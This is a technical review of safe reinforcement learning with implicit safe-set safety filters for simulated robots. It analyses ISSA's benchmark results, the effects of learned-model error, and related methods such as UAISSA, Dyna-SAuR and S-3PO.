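According to Zhao and colleagues, safety-critical tasks always involve a tradeoff between reward and safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal safeguard need not reduce reward beyond what safety requires. Such a safeguard intervenes only when an action would take the robot out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. An agent that trains with this safeguard and keeps it afterward can earn as much reward in the long run as the best safe policy.

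The agent can obtain the effect of any safe action by proposing it. If it proposes an unsafe action, it gets the effect of some safe action instead. Training with the safeguard therefore leaves the agent with exactly the safe options.

The two positions are compatible. The best safe policy may earn less reward than the best unrestricted one, because a robot that has to drive around hazards reaches fewer goals. The theorem rules out only any further loss caused by the safeguard.

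ISSA is not ideal in this sense, because its index makes the robot slow down earlier than it needs to, given how hard it can brake. But by the same argument, PPO-ISSA can in principle match the best policy in the smaller set of policies that obey ISSA's rule at every step, given enough training. The random search doesn't change this, since a random choice among permitted actions cannot be better than the best of them.

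The theorem concerns unlimited training, so it doesn't establish how quickly an agent learns. In experiments with a simulated car, Oh and colleagues found that a safeguard could speed up learning. One task was to drive quickly along a circle inside a square wall. Agents with a safeguard that simulated the car's path ahead learned faster and ended with a higher return than agents without one, probably because they wasted less time on crashes. When the task was to drive to a goal, the safeguard made little difference to the final return.

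### The agent may depend on its safeguard

An agent that trains with a safeguard may never learn to act safely without it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CBF-RL* with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. They trained policies with PPO and tested them in 1,000 random scenes. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal without a collision. The penalty lowered the reward when the policy proposed unsafe actions.

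| Used in training | Safeguard on in the test | Safeguard off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safeguard and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

With the safeguard off, the agent that had trained with it but without a penalty did worse than the agent that had trained with neither. It had no experience of collisions, and nothing in its reward discouraged it from proposing actions that would cause them. Yang and colleagues used a robot simpler than Point, one whose velocity the policy sets directly, so their exact figures do not apply to Point. But PPO-ISSA also trains without a penalty, and its zero-violation results are for the policy and the safeguard together, so anyone who deploys the policy should keep the safeguard running.

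### Results in the eight suites

The table shows each agent's average return over the last five rounds of training, divided by PPO's return in the same suite. The last column shows PPO-ISSA's return divided by the mean return of the three safe baselines (PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and PPO-SL).

| Suite | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPO-SL | PPO-ISSA | PPO-ISSA relative to the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
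| Goal-Hazard1-0.05 | 1.003 | 1.012 | 1.038 | 1.077 | 106% |
| Goal-Hazard4-0.05 | 0.983 | 1.022 | 1.014 | 0.961 | 95% |
| Goal-Hazard1-0.15 | 1.086 | 1.011 | 1.018 | 1.008 | 97% |
| Goal-Hazard4-0.15 | 0.948 | 0.932 | 1.038 | 0.895 | 92% |
| Goal-Pillar1-0.15 | 0.968 | 0.976 | 1.017 | 1.056 | 107% |
| Goal-Pillar4-0.15 | 1.035 | 1.060 | 1.094 | 0.965 | 91% |
| Push-Hazard1-0.15 | 1.124 | 0.872 | 1.107 | 0.841 | 81% |
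| Push-Hazard4-0.15 | 0.720 | 0.758 | 0.914 | 0.727 | 91% |

PPO-ISSA's cost was zero in every suite, both at the end of training and averaged over all of training. The average matters more because it includes the early rounds, when the policy was close to random. No other agent reached zero on either measure in any suite.

Zhao and colleagues report two cost measures. Episode cost is the total cost per episode in the last five rounds, and cost rate is the average cost over all of training. These are the full results for Goal-Hazard4-0.15, again relative to PPO:

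| Measure | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPO-SL | PPO-ISSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.948 | 0.932 | 1.038 | 0.895 |
| Episode cost | 0.581 | 0.328 | 0.948 | 0.000 |
| Cost rate | 0.645 | 0.303 | 1.063 | 0.000 |

In this suite, CPO's return was about 7% lower than PPO's, and its episode cost was two thirds lower. PPO-ISSA's return was about 10% lower than PPO's, and its episode cost was zero. The additional loss of 3 or 4 percentage points in return is worth accepting if a single violation can destroy the robot or injure someone.

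The other suites show a similar pattern. Except in Goal-Hazard1-0.05, CPO cut the episode cost by 45% to 77% and PPO-Lagrangian by 30% to 90%. PPO-SL's episode cost stayed within about 10% of PPO's in seven of the eight suites. In Goal-Hazard1-0.05, PPO-Lagrangian's episode cost was 59% higher than PPO's. The robot rarely meets this suite's single small hazard and collects little cost when it does, so a few crossings can change the percentage considerably.

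Some of the cost figures for the baselines may be copying errors. PPO-SL has the same pair of values, 0.948 and 1.063, in Goal-Hazard4-0.15 and Goal-Pillar1-0.15, although the two suites measure cost differently. CPO has an episode cost of 0.328 in three suites. Values are unlikely to match to three decimal places by chance. The repeated figures do not affect PPO-ISSA's zero costs or any of the returns.

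### How much of the difference is noise

PPO-ISSA got 7.7% more reward than PPO in Goal-Hazard1-0.05. Hazards do not slow the robot down and PPO's objective does not include their cost, so PPO could have learned the same behavior. The gain must have arisen during training, either by chance or because the safeguard changed what the agent explored.

PPO-Lagrangian's return of 1.124 in Push-Hazard1-0.15 is even more striking. It is 12% higher than PPO's, with a 64% lower episode cost, even though PPO-Lagrangian's objective includes a penalty that PPO's does not. With only five seeds, differences of this size may well be due to chance. The table of returns does not show the spread between seeds, so we cannot tell how reliable each figure is.

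The pillar suites are different because a collision physically stops the robot. A safeguard that prevents collisions can save time there, so PPO-ISSA's return of 1.056 with one pillar may be a real improvement. With four pillars, its return was 0.965.

On average, PPO-ISSA earned about as much reward as PPO with one obstacle, but 11% less with four. This makes sense because the safeguard intervenes more often when more of the floor is near an obstacle. The largest loss was in Push-Hazard4-0.15, where PPO-Lagrangian and CPO lost about as much. Most of that loss may therefore come from avoiding hazards, whatever the method. To push a box in a particular direction, the robot has to get behind it, and a nearby hazard can block the way.

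### Where the 95% comes from

The abstracts of both papers report that ISSA gains "95% ± 9% cumulative reward compared to state-of-the-art safe DRL methods" (DRL is deep reinforcement learning). Averaging the last column of the table of returns gives 95.1%, with a standard deviation of about 8%. Dividing PPO-ISSA's return by each of the three baselines' returns gives 24 ratios, with a mean of 95.4% and a standard deviation of 9.2%. The second result matches the published figure more closely, so Zhao and colleagues probably calculated it that way.

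The ± 9% is how much the ratio varies between suites and baselines. It is not a margin of error, and it doesn't include variation between seeds.

The average also combines quite different results. PPO-ISSA earned 98% as much reward as the three baselines with one obstacle and 92% with four. It earned 98% on the Goal task but only 86% on the Push task. Someone who wants to use ISSA in a crowded workplace should expect to lose more reward than the average suggests.

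The 95% also depends on the choice of baselines. PPO-ISSA earned 97% as much return when compared with only PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, and 91% as much when compared with PPO-SL, which hardly reduced the cost and behaved much like PPO without a safeguard. None of the three baselines met the cost limit of zero, so the 95% is relative to agents that were still unsafe. A better reference would be the highest return that any policy with no violations can earn, but nobody has measured that for these suites.

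### The four-legged robot

Zhao and colleagues also trained the four-legged Doggo on the Goal task with one hazard of radius 0.15 m, again with five seeds. PPO-ISSA had no violations and earned the highest return of all the agents. These results appear only as learning curves.

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned much less reward than PPO. The researchers conclude that such methods struggle to learn complex movements, and note that Safety Gym's creators found the same. A robot that has not yet learned to walk receives little reward, so a safety penalty can easily dominate its training. ISSA doesn't change the reward and rarely has to intervene while the robot is far from the hazard, so the agent can learn to walk almost as if there were no safeguard.

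This explains why PPO-ISSA did better than PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, but not why it did better than PPO. Since PPO could have learned the same movements, that difference must again come from exploration or chance.

The absence of violations is more surprising for Doggo than for Point. The design rule assumes that the robot can produce any combination of acceleration and turning rate within its limits during one time step. Zhao and colleagues state that both robots meet this condition, but how hard a walking robot can brake depends on which feet are on the ground. The result suggests that ISSA can work even when the assumption holds only roughly, although the scene had only one hazard and the robot usually had plenty of room.

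### Why the baselines did not reach zero

According to Zhao and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO failed because they learn what is unsafe by trial and error. PPO-SL also failed, even though it corrects each action before the robot moves, as the safeguard does. The researchers give two reasons. First, PPO-SL assumes that the next cost is a linear function of the action, but the simulated physics is strongly nonlinear. Second, it works directly with the user's cost function, and there may be no action that lowers this cost in the next step.

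The second reason is probably more important. As with the distance-only index, even a perfect model would predict little difference between actions over a single step. The hazard cost makes this worse because it is zero everywhere outside the circle, so a safety layer that predicts only this cost cannot react until the robot is about to enter it.

The published comparison cannot separate the two reasons, because ISSA and PPO-SL differ in both respects. A simple experiment could separate them by giving PPO-SL the safety index φ in place of the cost. PPO-SL would then have the same early warning as ISSA and differ mainly in its linear model. If its violations disappeared, PPO-ISSA's results would be due mostly to the index rather than the search.

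### A perfect simulator, for one agent only

The most important limitation of these results is that the safeguard queried MuJoCo, the same simulator that then moved the robot. Each query showed exactly what an action would do, so the model error was zero. An action that passed the check could not break the rule when the robot carried it out.

Under these conditions, ISSA can fail only if no safe action exists, if the search misses every safe action, or if the index permits a dangerous move. The experiments therefore test the index and the search, but not how well the method works when predictions are wrong. They are still useful because the time steps were not vanishingly short and several obstacles may have been critical at once. But all the obstacles were fixed and n was 1, so braking in a straight line keeps every index from rising, as explained earlier. A safe action was therefore probably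 always available, at least for Point.

It is also unclear why an agent with a perfect simulator would need to avoid violations during training. A collision in MuJoCo does no harm, so the agent could crash as often as necessary in simulation and be deployed only after training. Violations during training do matter for a physical robot, but its simulator would never be perfect.

The comparison with the other agents is also unequal because none of them could test an action before taking it. The safeguard needs the positions and velocities of the robot and the obstacles to compute φ, while the policies use only sensor readings.

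The queries do not count as training experience either, although there can be many of them. Suppose one step in ten needs a correction, and each correction takes 110 queries, the maximum estimated earlier for ten directions. In a training round of 30,000 steps, the safeguard would make 30,000 queries to check the reference actions and 330,000 to find replacements, which is twelve times as many simulated steps as the agent takes.

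A fairer test would give CPO as many extra simulator steps for practice as ISSA uses for its queries. CPO would have collisions during that practice, but ISSA also has collisions in its queries, where it simulates unsafe actions to reject them. If those simulated collisions do not count as violations, collisions in a separate practice simulator should not count either. CPO would probably still not reach zero violations, because it limits them only on average, but it might come much closer.

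It would also help to compare ISSA with a simpler safeguard that has the same access. For example, a safeguard could check each reference action with a single query and brake if the action failed. This should be about as safe as ISSA for Point among fixed obstacles, so the difference in return would show how much the agent gains when the safeguard searches for a nearby action instead of braking.

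### Repeating the experiments

For the index parameters needed to repeat the runs, Zhao and colleagues list n = 1 and η = 0 for all suites, with k = 0.375 for obstacles of size 0.05 and k = 0.5 for size 0.15.

It is not clear why k depends on the size of the obstacle. With n = 1, the smallest permitted k depends only on the robot's top speed and braking. If Point brakes at 2.5 m/s², the same as its maximum acceleration, then k = 0.375 satisfies the rule up to 0.94 m/s and k = 0.5 up to 1.25 m/s. The parameter tables do not include a top speed. If Point stays below 0.94 m/s, k = 0.375 would be enough for every suite, and k = 0.5 makes the robot more cautious than necessary. At higher speeds, k = 0.375 breaks the rule.

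Neither theorem strictly covers these runs, because they use η = 0 and time steps of 0.02 s. The absence of violations is therefore better treated as an experimental result, although Zhao and colleagues credit it to the first theorem.

The list omits σ, but the example command on TairanHe's code page sets it to 0.04, with n = 1 and k = 1. If the published runs used this σ, a stationary robot had to stay at least 9 cm from the center of a hazard with a 5 cm radius. The example's k is at least twice the published value, so copying the command will produce a more cautious robot.

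The journal paper, published four years after the 2021 version, reports the same headline figure for the same suites and baselines, which date from 2017 to 2019. It therefore adds little evidence about how ISSA compares with newer methods. Oh and colleagues ran experiments in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, but did not include ISSA.

No independent group appears to have repeated the PPO-ISSA experiments. The closest to a replication is *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which shares an author, Changliu Liu, with the ISSA paper and uses PPO-ISSA as a baseline in Safety Gym. Its own method, the safe set actor-critic, uses the same safety index but learns from experience how actions change the index, so it needs no simulator. Ma and colleagues report no violations once training has converged,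 and performance comparable to PPO-ISSA's. This suggests that the index is useful without ISSA's search, although an agent that has to learn the effects of its actions can still violate the limit during training.

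## Replacing the simulator with a learned model

In the benchmark, the safeguard queried the same simulator that moved the robot, so its predictions were exact. Zhao and colleagues also allow a learned model, but they do not analyze its accuracy and leave random effects to future work. With an imperfect model, an action that passes the check may still raise the index when the robot carries it out.

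### Leaving room for error in the test

Let e_d be the largest error in the predicted distance after one step, and e_v the largest error in the predicted approach speed. With n = 1, the index is σ + d_min − d − k·ḋ, so the predicted index is wrong by at most

e = e_d + k·e_v.

The simplest repair is to accept an action only if it would pass even with the worst error:

φ(predicted) + e ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0}.

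The ISSA papers do not include this margin, but the example robot shows how it can restrict the allowed actions. With k = 1 and steps of 0.02 s, full braking at top speed lowers the index by 0.0204 per step. Errors of 1 mm and 0.01 m/s add up to e = 0.011. If the index is at zero and η = 0, an action has to lower the predicted index by at least 0.011, which full braking does. If the speed error is 0.05 m/s instead, e is 0.051, and no action lowers the index enough.

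This assumes that the model predicts the effect of braking correctly. If it underestimates the effect by the full 0.011, the predicted drop is only 0.0094, and the safeguard rejects full braking even though it is safe. Full braking is certain to pass only if 2e ≤ 0.0204, so an error of 0.011 is slightly too large.

A larger k helps only up to a point, because it also magnifies the speed error. Full braking changes the speed by 0.04 m/s per step, so no value of k is enough once the speed error e_v reaches 0.02 m/s. With a speed error of 0.015 m/s and a distance error of 1 mm, k must be at least 2.16. The robot then has to start slowing down 2.35 m from an obstacle instead of 1.19 m.

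Without the margin, small prediction errors can add up, even though the safeguard measures the state again before each action and so does not base one prediction on another. With η = 0, as in the benchmark, the safeguard uses any positive index it measures as the new limit. A model that always predicts the index 0.011 too low could therefore let the actual index rise to 0.11 in ten steps, or 0.2 s.

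### A model that estimates its own error

The margin requires a known error bound, and most learned models do not come with one. Zhao, He and Liu (2022) propose the Uncertainty-Aware Implicit Safe Set Algorithm (UAISSA), a version of ISSA that obtains the bound from the model. They presented it in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* at the 2023 Learning for Dynamics and Control conference.

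UAISSA learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from examples. For each state and action, the Gaussian process predicts the next state μ and gives a standard deviation s, which measures the prediction's uncertainty. UAISSA assumes measurements without noise, so s is zero at every recorded example. The standard deviation grows with distance from the examples.

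The safeguard accepts an action if

φ(μ) + L_φ·λ·s < max{φ(x) − η, 0}.

The multiplier λ is large enough that the true next state lies within λ·s of μ with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant L_φ is the most the index can change per unit change in the state. The product L_φ·λ·s replaces e but varies from action to action, so the safeguard is stricter where there is less data.

For n = 1, the paper sets L_φ to max{1, k} times the sum of two similar constants, one for d and one for ḋ. This is stricter than necessary. If the state consists of only distance and approach speed and k is 1, the formula gives L_φ = 2 and counts errors of 1 mm and 0.01 m/s as 0.022 instead of 0.011. The example robot can't tolerate an error of 0.022. A designer who knows the distance and speed errors separately should use e_d + k·e_v instead.

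The online search hardly changes. AdamBA still steps outward from the reference action and bisects, but it queries the Gaussian process instead of the simulator and treats an action as safe if it passes the stricter test.

### Making sure that some action passes

A stricter test may leave no acceptable action, so UAISSA also needs a new design rule. It depends on how much the robot can raise ḋ in one step, for example by braking. Let g be the largest increase available in the robot's worst state. Zhao and colleagues assume that g is positive, and prepare the model and the index as follows:

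1. Cover the state space with a grid, so that every state is within a distance τ of a grid state. Distance here is the sum of the differences in all components.
2. At each grid state, try actions until one raises ḋ by more than g/2. Record the state, the action and the next state.
3. Fit the Gaussian process to these records.
4. Check whether τ is small enough for the proof. If it isn't, choose a finer grid and start again.
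5. Set σ = 0 and n = 1, and choose k from the records.

In a state between grid points, the robot can use the action recorded at the nearest grid state. The action's effect will differ slightly from its effect at the grid state, and the model will be slightly uncertain. The proof limits both the difference and the uncertainty, and requires the recorded action to pass the test by enough to cover both. It counts the model's uncertainty twice, for the same reason that the example robot needed 2e, because the prediction may be too pessimistic and the test then adds its own margin.

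For each record, k must exceed

(η + distance lost) / (increase in ḋ − error terms),

and it must also exceed 1. The printed formula has a sign error. It subtracts the first error term but adds the others, while the proof subtracts them all. Anyone who copies the formula may get a k that is too small.

A wheeled robot barely satisfies the assumption that g is positive. If the example robot is parked with an obstacle directly to its side, neither driving nor turning alone changes ḋ at first. If it does both for one step, turning at 4 rad/s, it can raise ḋ by about 0.003 m/s, compared with 0.04 m/s for full braking in a head-on approach. The largest permitted τ is proportional to the square of g, so this one position makes the grid more than 150 times finer.

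### Why a finer grid may not help

The limit on τ depends on the number of grid states, N. Halving τ for a robot with a four-dimensional state multiplies N by 16. The paper's bound on the model's uncertainty contains the square root of τ·N, so the bound grows as the grid gets finer, and step 4 may never succeed. Zhao and colleagues write that the error terms vanish as τ goes to zero, but their formula does not imply this when the state has more than one dimension.

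The fault is in the bound, since a Gaussian process normally becomes more certain with more data. For a different reason, the appendix introduces another bound that depends on τ but not on N, and this one does go to zero. It would also be the better choice for the main theorem.

The recorded data also cover few actions, because the grid spans only states and each state has one recorded action, typically one that moves the robot away from danger. Other actions may be far from any example, so the model is uncertain about them. Near an obstacle, the safeguard will therefore tend to accept only actions similar to the recorded one, and the robot may swerve or brake when a small correction would have been enough. Farther away, the index is well below zero, so the safeguard can accept actions with more uncertain outcomes.

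### What a probability of 1 − δ means over a long run

Theorem 9 of the UAISSA paper covers a single step. If φ is at or below zero now, it will be at or below zero after the next action with probability 1 − δ. A robot takes 50 steps per second. If each step carried an independent 1% risk, φ would stay at or below zero for 100 steps (2 seconds) with a probability of 37%, and for 1,000 steps (20 seconds) with a probability of 0.004%.

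The theorem relies on an error bound that holds for each state and action separately. The appendix includes a stronger bound, which Lederer and colleagues proved in 2019, that holds for all states and actions at once. If the model's error bands contain the true dynamics everywhere, no step can go wrong because of model error. With the stronger bound, the 1% is therefore the chance that the bands miss the true dynamics somewhere, and it does not grow with the number of steps.

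Zhao and colleagues use this stronger bound, with δ = 1%, in their robot arm experiment. They could have stated a much stronger theorem for the same setup, if the other assumptions hold, because reducing δ widens the error bands only slightly. The multiplier in this bound is √(2·log(M/δ)), where M is the number of small cells needed to cover all states and actions. If M is a million, reducing δ from 1% to 0.001% widens the bands by 17%.

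Running the robot many times with the same model does not test this probability, because whether the bands contain the true dynamics does not change between runs. A flawed model can fail in the same place every time. The bound also requires a known limit on how fast the dynamics change and a suitable kernel, the function that sets how similar the outcomes of nearby actions should be. When the dynamics are unknown, a designer has to estimate that limit, and the stated probability does not account for errors in the estimate.

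*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead obtains a guarantee for the whole path by drawing many possible dynamics functions from a Gaussian process and enforcing the constraints on all of them. With enough draws, there is a high probability that at least one is close to the true dynamics everywhere. According to the paper, its proof can require a large number of draws. ISSA would have to run every query once per draw, so 100 draws would increase a search from 110 queries to 11,000.

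### The robot arm

Zhao and colleagues tested the full procedure on a simulated planar arm with two joints and 1 m links, with a wall 1 m from its base. The state consists of the two joint angles and the two joint speeds, which are limited to 0.1 rad/s. They started with τ = 0.5 and reduced it by 1% at a time, which takes about 105 rounds to reach the final value of 0.174. The grid at that value gave 2,516 examples, and with η = 0.05 the design rule gave k = 2.54.

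To check that safe actions exist, they tried 100 combinations of joint speeds at each of many arm positions. Many states had no safe action with k = 0.1, but every tested state had one with k = 2.54. They also ran the arm for 2,000 steps with random commands. The true index stayed below the model's upper bound, and that bound stayed within the limit. This run is a weak test of the model because it lasted only two seconds, at 1 ms per step, and a joint limited to 0.1 rad/s can turn by only about 11 degrees in that time.

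The reported τ also doesn't satisfy the printed condition. Measured at the tip of the arm, ḋ always lies between −0.2 and 0.2 m/s, so g is at most 0.4. The other constants in the condition are at least 1. Even with no model uncertainty, τ would have to be at most (0.4/8)² = 0.0025, about 1/70 of the reported 0.174. A grid that fine would need at least 30 billion states. Perhaps the researchers used a looser condition in their code. Either way, the evidence that k = 2.54 works for this arm comes from the tests, not the theorem.

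### Safety Gym without the exact simulator

Using a Gaussian process requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every example, which is impractical for large datasets. For Safety Gym, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a deep Gaussian process, an approximation that uses a neural network. They note that the theoretical guarantee no longer holds. The network predicts twelve readings from the robot's motion sensors but not the lidar readings, which they found too hard to predict.

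The table shows results for one Goal suite and one Push suite, relative to PPO without a safeguard.

| Agent | Goal: return | Goal: cost rate | Push: return | Push: cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.079 | 0.794 | 1.008 | 0.353 |
| CPO | 1.022 | 0.436 | 0.990 | 0.258 |
| PPO-SL | 0.997 | 1.035 | 1.011 | 1.071 |
| PPO-UAISSA | 0.939 | 0.010 | 0.884 | 0.001 |

PPO-UAISSA reduced the cost by at least 99% in both suites and lost 6% to 12% of the return. With the exact simulator, PPO-ISSA's cost was zero. The remaining cost probably comes from model error, but an incomplete search could also cause it, and the two papers used different settings.

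The comparison with PPO-SL is useful because both safeguards learned from recorded data. But PPO-SL uses a linear model and has no safety index or error margin, so the table cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

### Where the training data come from

The Safety Gym model learned from a million steps of data collected by an ordinary PPO agent, which had no safeguard and drove into hazards along the way. At 0.02 s per step, a physical robot would have to drive this way for more than five and a half hours before the safeguard could be switched on.

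PPO-UAISSA's cost rate evidently leaves these violations out. Including a million steps at PPO's full cost would raise the Push result above 0.001 in any run shorter than a billion steps. The near-zero figure therefore covers only training after the model has been learned. A robot that has to be safe from its first movement needs another source of data for learning the model.

The grid method is no safer, because the robot must start from every grid state, including those in which it is about to hit something, and try actions there until one works. This is harmless in a simulator, but someone with a simulator that accurate could query it directly and use ISSA without a learned model. Zhao and colleagues motivate UAISSA by pointing out that recorded motion is easier to obtain than a simulator, but ordinary recordings do not follow a grid or contain the action the rule requires in each state.

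The number of examples needed also rises steeply with the number of state components. The arm's 2,516 examples correspond to about seven values for each of its four components. At the same resolution, the twelve sensor readings in Safety Gym would take about 16 billion examples, and an arm with seven joints, which has 14 state components, would take about 800 billion. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest parallel computing. With ten thousand processors, each would still have to handle 80 million states for the seven-joint arm.

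Other methods collect data gradually and stay in states where they can already predict the outcome. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the robot follows a plan only if it ends in a known safe set and is safe under every version of the dynamics that fits the data so far. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025), the controller starts with a known barrier function, which plays much the same role as the safety index, and explores when it needs more data to ensure safety. Similarly, a wheeled robot with a valid safety index could start slowly in open space, where even large prediction errors do no harm, and go faster or closer to obstacles as its error bound shrinks.

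### A safeguard trained inside the model

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, a method that expands its safe region in this way. It needs only a description of the failure states and some initial data, not a safety index from the designer.

Dyna-SAuR trains a model made up of seven neural networks that each predict the next state, and it treats the model as unreliable where their predictions disagree strongly. Another network, the filter, then learns by trial and error inside the model, with a reward for each step in which the simulated robot avoids both failure and unreliable regions. Next, the agent trains with the filter in place, and its real movements provide data for improving the model. As the reliable region grows, the filter can allow more actions.

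At each step, the filter outputs a half-space of permitted actions, and the safeguard picks the action in it closest to the reference action. The learned dynamics are needed only during training, so the robot does not have to wait for a search like ISSA's. However, the method relies on the half-space assumption that Zhao and colleagues criticize in PPO-SL.

The experiments tested Dyna-SAuR on CartPole, a cart that has to reach a goal while balancing a pole, and on Walker, a two-legged robot with a 17-dimensional state and six controls, using ten random seeds per agent. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods, and at most one failure per seed on CartPole. Its return was the highest of the safe methods on CartPole and about the same as PPO-Lagrangian's on Walker. A model-based method without a safeguard had a higher return on both tasks.

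Eisele and colleagues also checked the model on CartPole by comparing its predictions with the real simulator over a grid of states, with 32 actions in each. Every tested prediction in the region the method classified as reliable had an error below 0.01, and the model was accurate over a considerably larger region. Disagreement between networks was therefore a conservative indicator of accuracy on this task, but the paper doesn't report the same check for Walker.

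Here, too, the failure counts begin only after the initial data collection. CartPole needed 30,000 initial steps and Walker four million, as many as in 100 rounds of Dyna-SAuR's own training. The researchers collected these data without safety constraints, using controllers that kept the robot upright but replacing every second action with a random one. Walker needs so much data because the model must be accurate for half of a six-dimensional action space in each state. Dyna-SAuR replaces UAISSA's grid over states with dense coverage of actions, which also becomes harder to achieve as the robot gets more complex.

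### How much safety is lost to a learned model

*V-OCBF* (2025) isolates the effect of model error better than the Safety Gym results do, because it compares the same safeguard with known and with learned dynamics, using 500 episodes for each. The third row is for a different safeguard, whose barrier function was learned through the model.

| Setup | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics for choosing actions | 99.52 | 55.91 |
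| Learned dynamics for choosing actions | 98.28 | 54.93 |
| Barrier also learned through the model | 94.64 | 46.40 |

Using learned dynamics to choose actions reduced reward only slightly. The paper calls the method robust to moderate model error, but the shortfall from a perfect safety score rose from 0.48 to 1.72, a large increase if every failure is a collision. The third row suggests that a learned model does more harm when it also determines what counts as safe. This favors ISSA's approach of deriving the index from speed and braking limits and using the model only to check actions, if those limits are known.

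*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) learns both the dynamics and the barrier, and plans 25 or 40 steps ahead. Its Proposition 3 is a version of the stricter test for random dynamics. If an action passes in the model by at least L·(ε_μ + ε_q), it also meets the condition in reality, on average. L is the most the barrier can change per unit change in the state, and ε_μ and ε_q are the model's errors in the mean and the spread of the next state. The training encourages such a margin, but nothing checks that it is larger than the actual error.

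In six simulated tasks, the trained robots had no violations in 1,000 test episodes per task, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The bound on the probability of leaving the safe set was close to zero over the next 25 steps, or half a second, but rose near obstacles over 40 and 50 steps. The guarantee therefore covers a much shorter time than the episodes, which last at least 20 seconds in the path-following tasks. The researchers also computed the bound with the true noise distribution, which would be unknown for a real robot.

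### Adjusting the margin while the robot moves

A model's estimate of its uncertainty can be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, point out that several networks can make similar predictions that are all wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a model can predict wrongly even in a situation that resembles its training data. Both papers concern world models, which compress observations such as camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how those numbers will change.

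After each step, Cao and Bansal's method measures the error directly by comparing the predicted latent state with the one inferred from new observations, and widens or narrows the safety margin accordingly. In simulations and on hardware, it had significantly fewer failures than earlier filters and still completed its tasks. ISSA could easily do the same, because it already predicts φ for the action it chooses and measures φ one step later.

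But for braking, this feedback may come late. Suppose a wet floor halves the example robot's braking to 1 m/s². While the robot drives at constant speed, its predictions are correct and the margin stays small. The error appears only when the robot brakes, which is often when it is already close to an obstacle. With k = 1, full braking then lowers the index by 0.0002 per step instead of the predicted 0.0204, so the robot can barely keep the index from rising and cannot make up for braking late. Occasional test braking in open space would reveal the problem earlier.

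A wide margin can also rule out safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines filters that cannot distinguish a safe action from a dangerous one because the latent state leaves out the relevant detail. If the designer sets such a filter to accept almost no failures, it rejects both actions. Similarly, if ISSA used a model that did not record whether the floor was wet, it would have to allow for weak brakes everywhere, and the example robot would keep the longer stopping distance even on a dry floor.

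## Choosing between this method and other black-box safeguards

ISSA requires a simulator fast enough to query while the robot moves, and a safety index whose parameters fit the robot's speed and brakes. With both, it corrects actions from the first step of training and is proven to keep the robot safe under certain conditions. Other methods drop one or both requirements, but they usually allow collisions during training, give a weaker guarantee or need more computation per step.

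### Using the safeguard only during training

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), whose group invented ISSA, object in *Learn With Imagination* that monitoring the policy takes complex computation and that nothing guarantees the policy itself learns to act safely. They add that a digital twin of the real environment is often too costly to use after deployment. Their method, S-3PO (Safe Set Guided State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization), trains the policy with ISSA and then removes the safeguard.

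The policy therefore has to learn which of its proposals were dangerous, even though the robot never carried them out. Whenever ISSA replaces the reference action uʳ with u, S-3PO records an "imaginary" cost:

Δφ = φ(f(x, uʳ)) − φ(f(x, u)).

If the reference action would have raised the index to 0.02 and the replacement keeps it at zero, the cost is 0.02. The safeguard has already simulated both actions, so computing the cost requires no extra simulation.

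S-3PO limits the largest imaginary cost in an episode. It tracks the highest cost so far and adds up the increases in it. For costs of 0, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, the highest cost rises by 0.02 and then by 0.01, which add up to the maximum, 0.03. This turns the maximum into a sum, so an update similar to CPO's can hold the maximum's expected value at zero.

According to the paper's Lemma 5, a policy that never triggers the safeguard in training will follow the same safe path from the same starting state when the safeguard is removed. If ISSA always finds a safe action, the imaginary cost is never negative, so an expected maximum of exactly zero would mean that corrections have probability zero. But S-3PO estimates this expectation from a limited number of episodes, which may not include a rare correction. Zhao and colleagues caution that the lemma does not cover policies that meet the condition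 only in expectation.

S-3PO was tested on GUARD, a benchmark similar to Safety Gym, with two random seeds per task. The comparison agent, TRPO-ISSA, combines ISSA with TRPO, the algorithm that PPO was designed to simplify. Ant is a four-legged robot with eight controls, and Walker is a two-legged robot with ten. The table shows how often the safeguard intervened at the end of training, and the cost per episode after it was removed.

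| Robot and obstacles | Corrections per 100 steps: TRPO-ISSA | S-3PO | Cost without safeguard: TRPO-ISSA | S-3PO | S-3PO's return relative to TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1 hazard | 27.1 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 94% |
| Point, 8 hazards | 34.3 | 3.4 | 0.087 | 0.171 | 95% |
| Point, 8 pillars | 35.2 | 2.3 | 0.691 | 0.015 | 78% |
| Ant, 1 hazard | 2.8 | 0.01 | 0.383 | 0 | 84% |
| Walker, 1 hazard | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.354 | 0.344 | 101% |

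S-3PO cut Point's corrections by about 90% or more, but it had no such effect on Walker, and with eight pillars its return fell by more than a fifth. The zeros are also limited evidence, because each test without the safeguard lasted only 10,000 steps, or about ten full-length episodes per seed.

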